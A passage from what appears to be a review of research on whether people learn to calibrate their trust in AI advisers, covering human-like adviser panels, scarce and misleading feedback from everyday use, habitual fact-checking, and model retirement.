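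*More Isn't Always Better* (2026) tested a panel of three AI advisers with photographs, names and a conversational tone. People made decisions about as accurately with this panel as with a plain one. Only about 30 people per task used the human-like panel, so the study could have missed a moderate difference.

### Why practice may not be enough

If people need feedback to calibrate their trust in AI, regular use may not be enough, because feedback is scarce outside experiments. Jones and colleagues point out that people mostly ask AI about things they don't already know, so they are badly placed to notice errors. Even when people see the results of financial or career advice, those results depend on much besides the advice, and a question about history or a quarrel may never get a definite answer.

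Errors are also rarer than they were. Someone who asks 20 questions of a system that is wrong 5 per cent of the time has a 36 per cent chance of getting no wrong answers. The errors people notice can also be a misleading sample. Suppose one system gets 5 questions in 100 wrong, but so plausibly that its user notices only one of the errors, while another gets 2 in 100 wrong, both obviously. Someone who used both would notice more errors from the second system and so trust the less accurate one more, and further practice would only make them surer of that judgement.

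People could correct the sample by checking, but checking seems to be more a habit than a response to doubt. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, 82 people visited an ordinary website for all six questions and 63 did so for none. The chatbot's accuracy had no detectable effect on whether they looked, and visiting more of these websites was not associated with better answers. People who consulted other AI tools did better, but they were no more accurate on the questions where they consulted more of them than usual, so they may just have been better at finding answers. Exposure to AI doesn't guarantee knowledge of it either. In one of Tully and colleagues' studies, people who had used AI tools more often in the previous six months knew less about AI.

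A user who has learned where a system goes wrong may not be able to use that knowledge for long. Yazan and colleagues had planned to take their questions from a collection that earlier models had failed, but current models could answer most of them, so they had to write five of their six questions themselves. Jones and colleagues used GPT-4.5 in their first experiment but had to switch to GPT-5 for the fourth because OpenAI had retired the older model.
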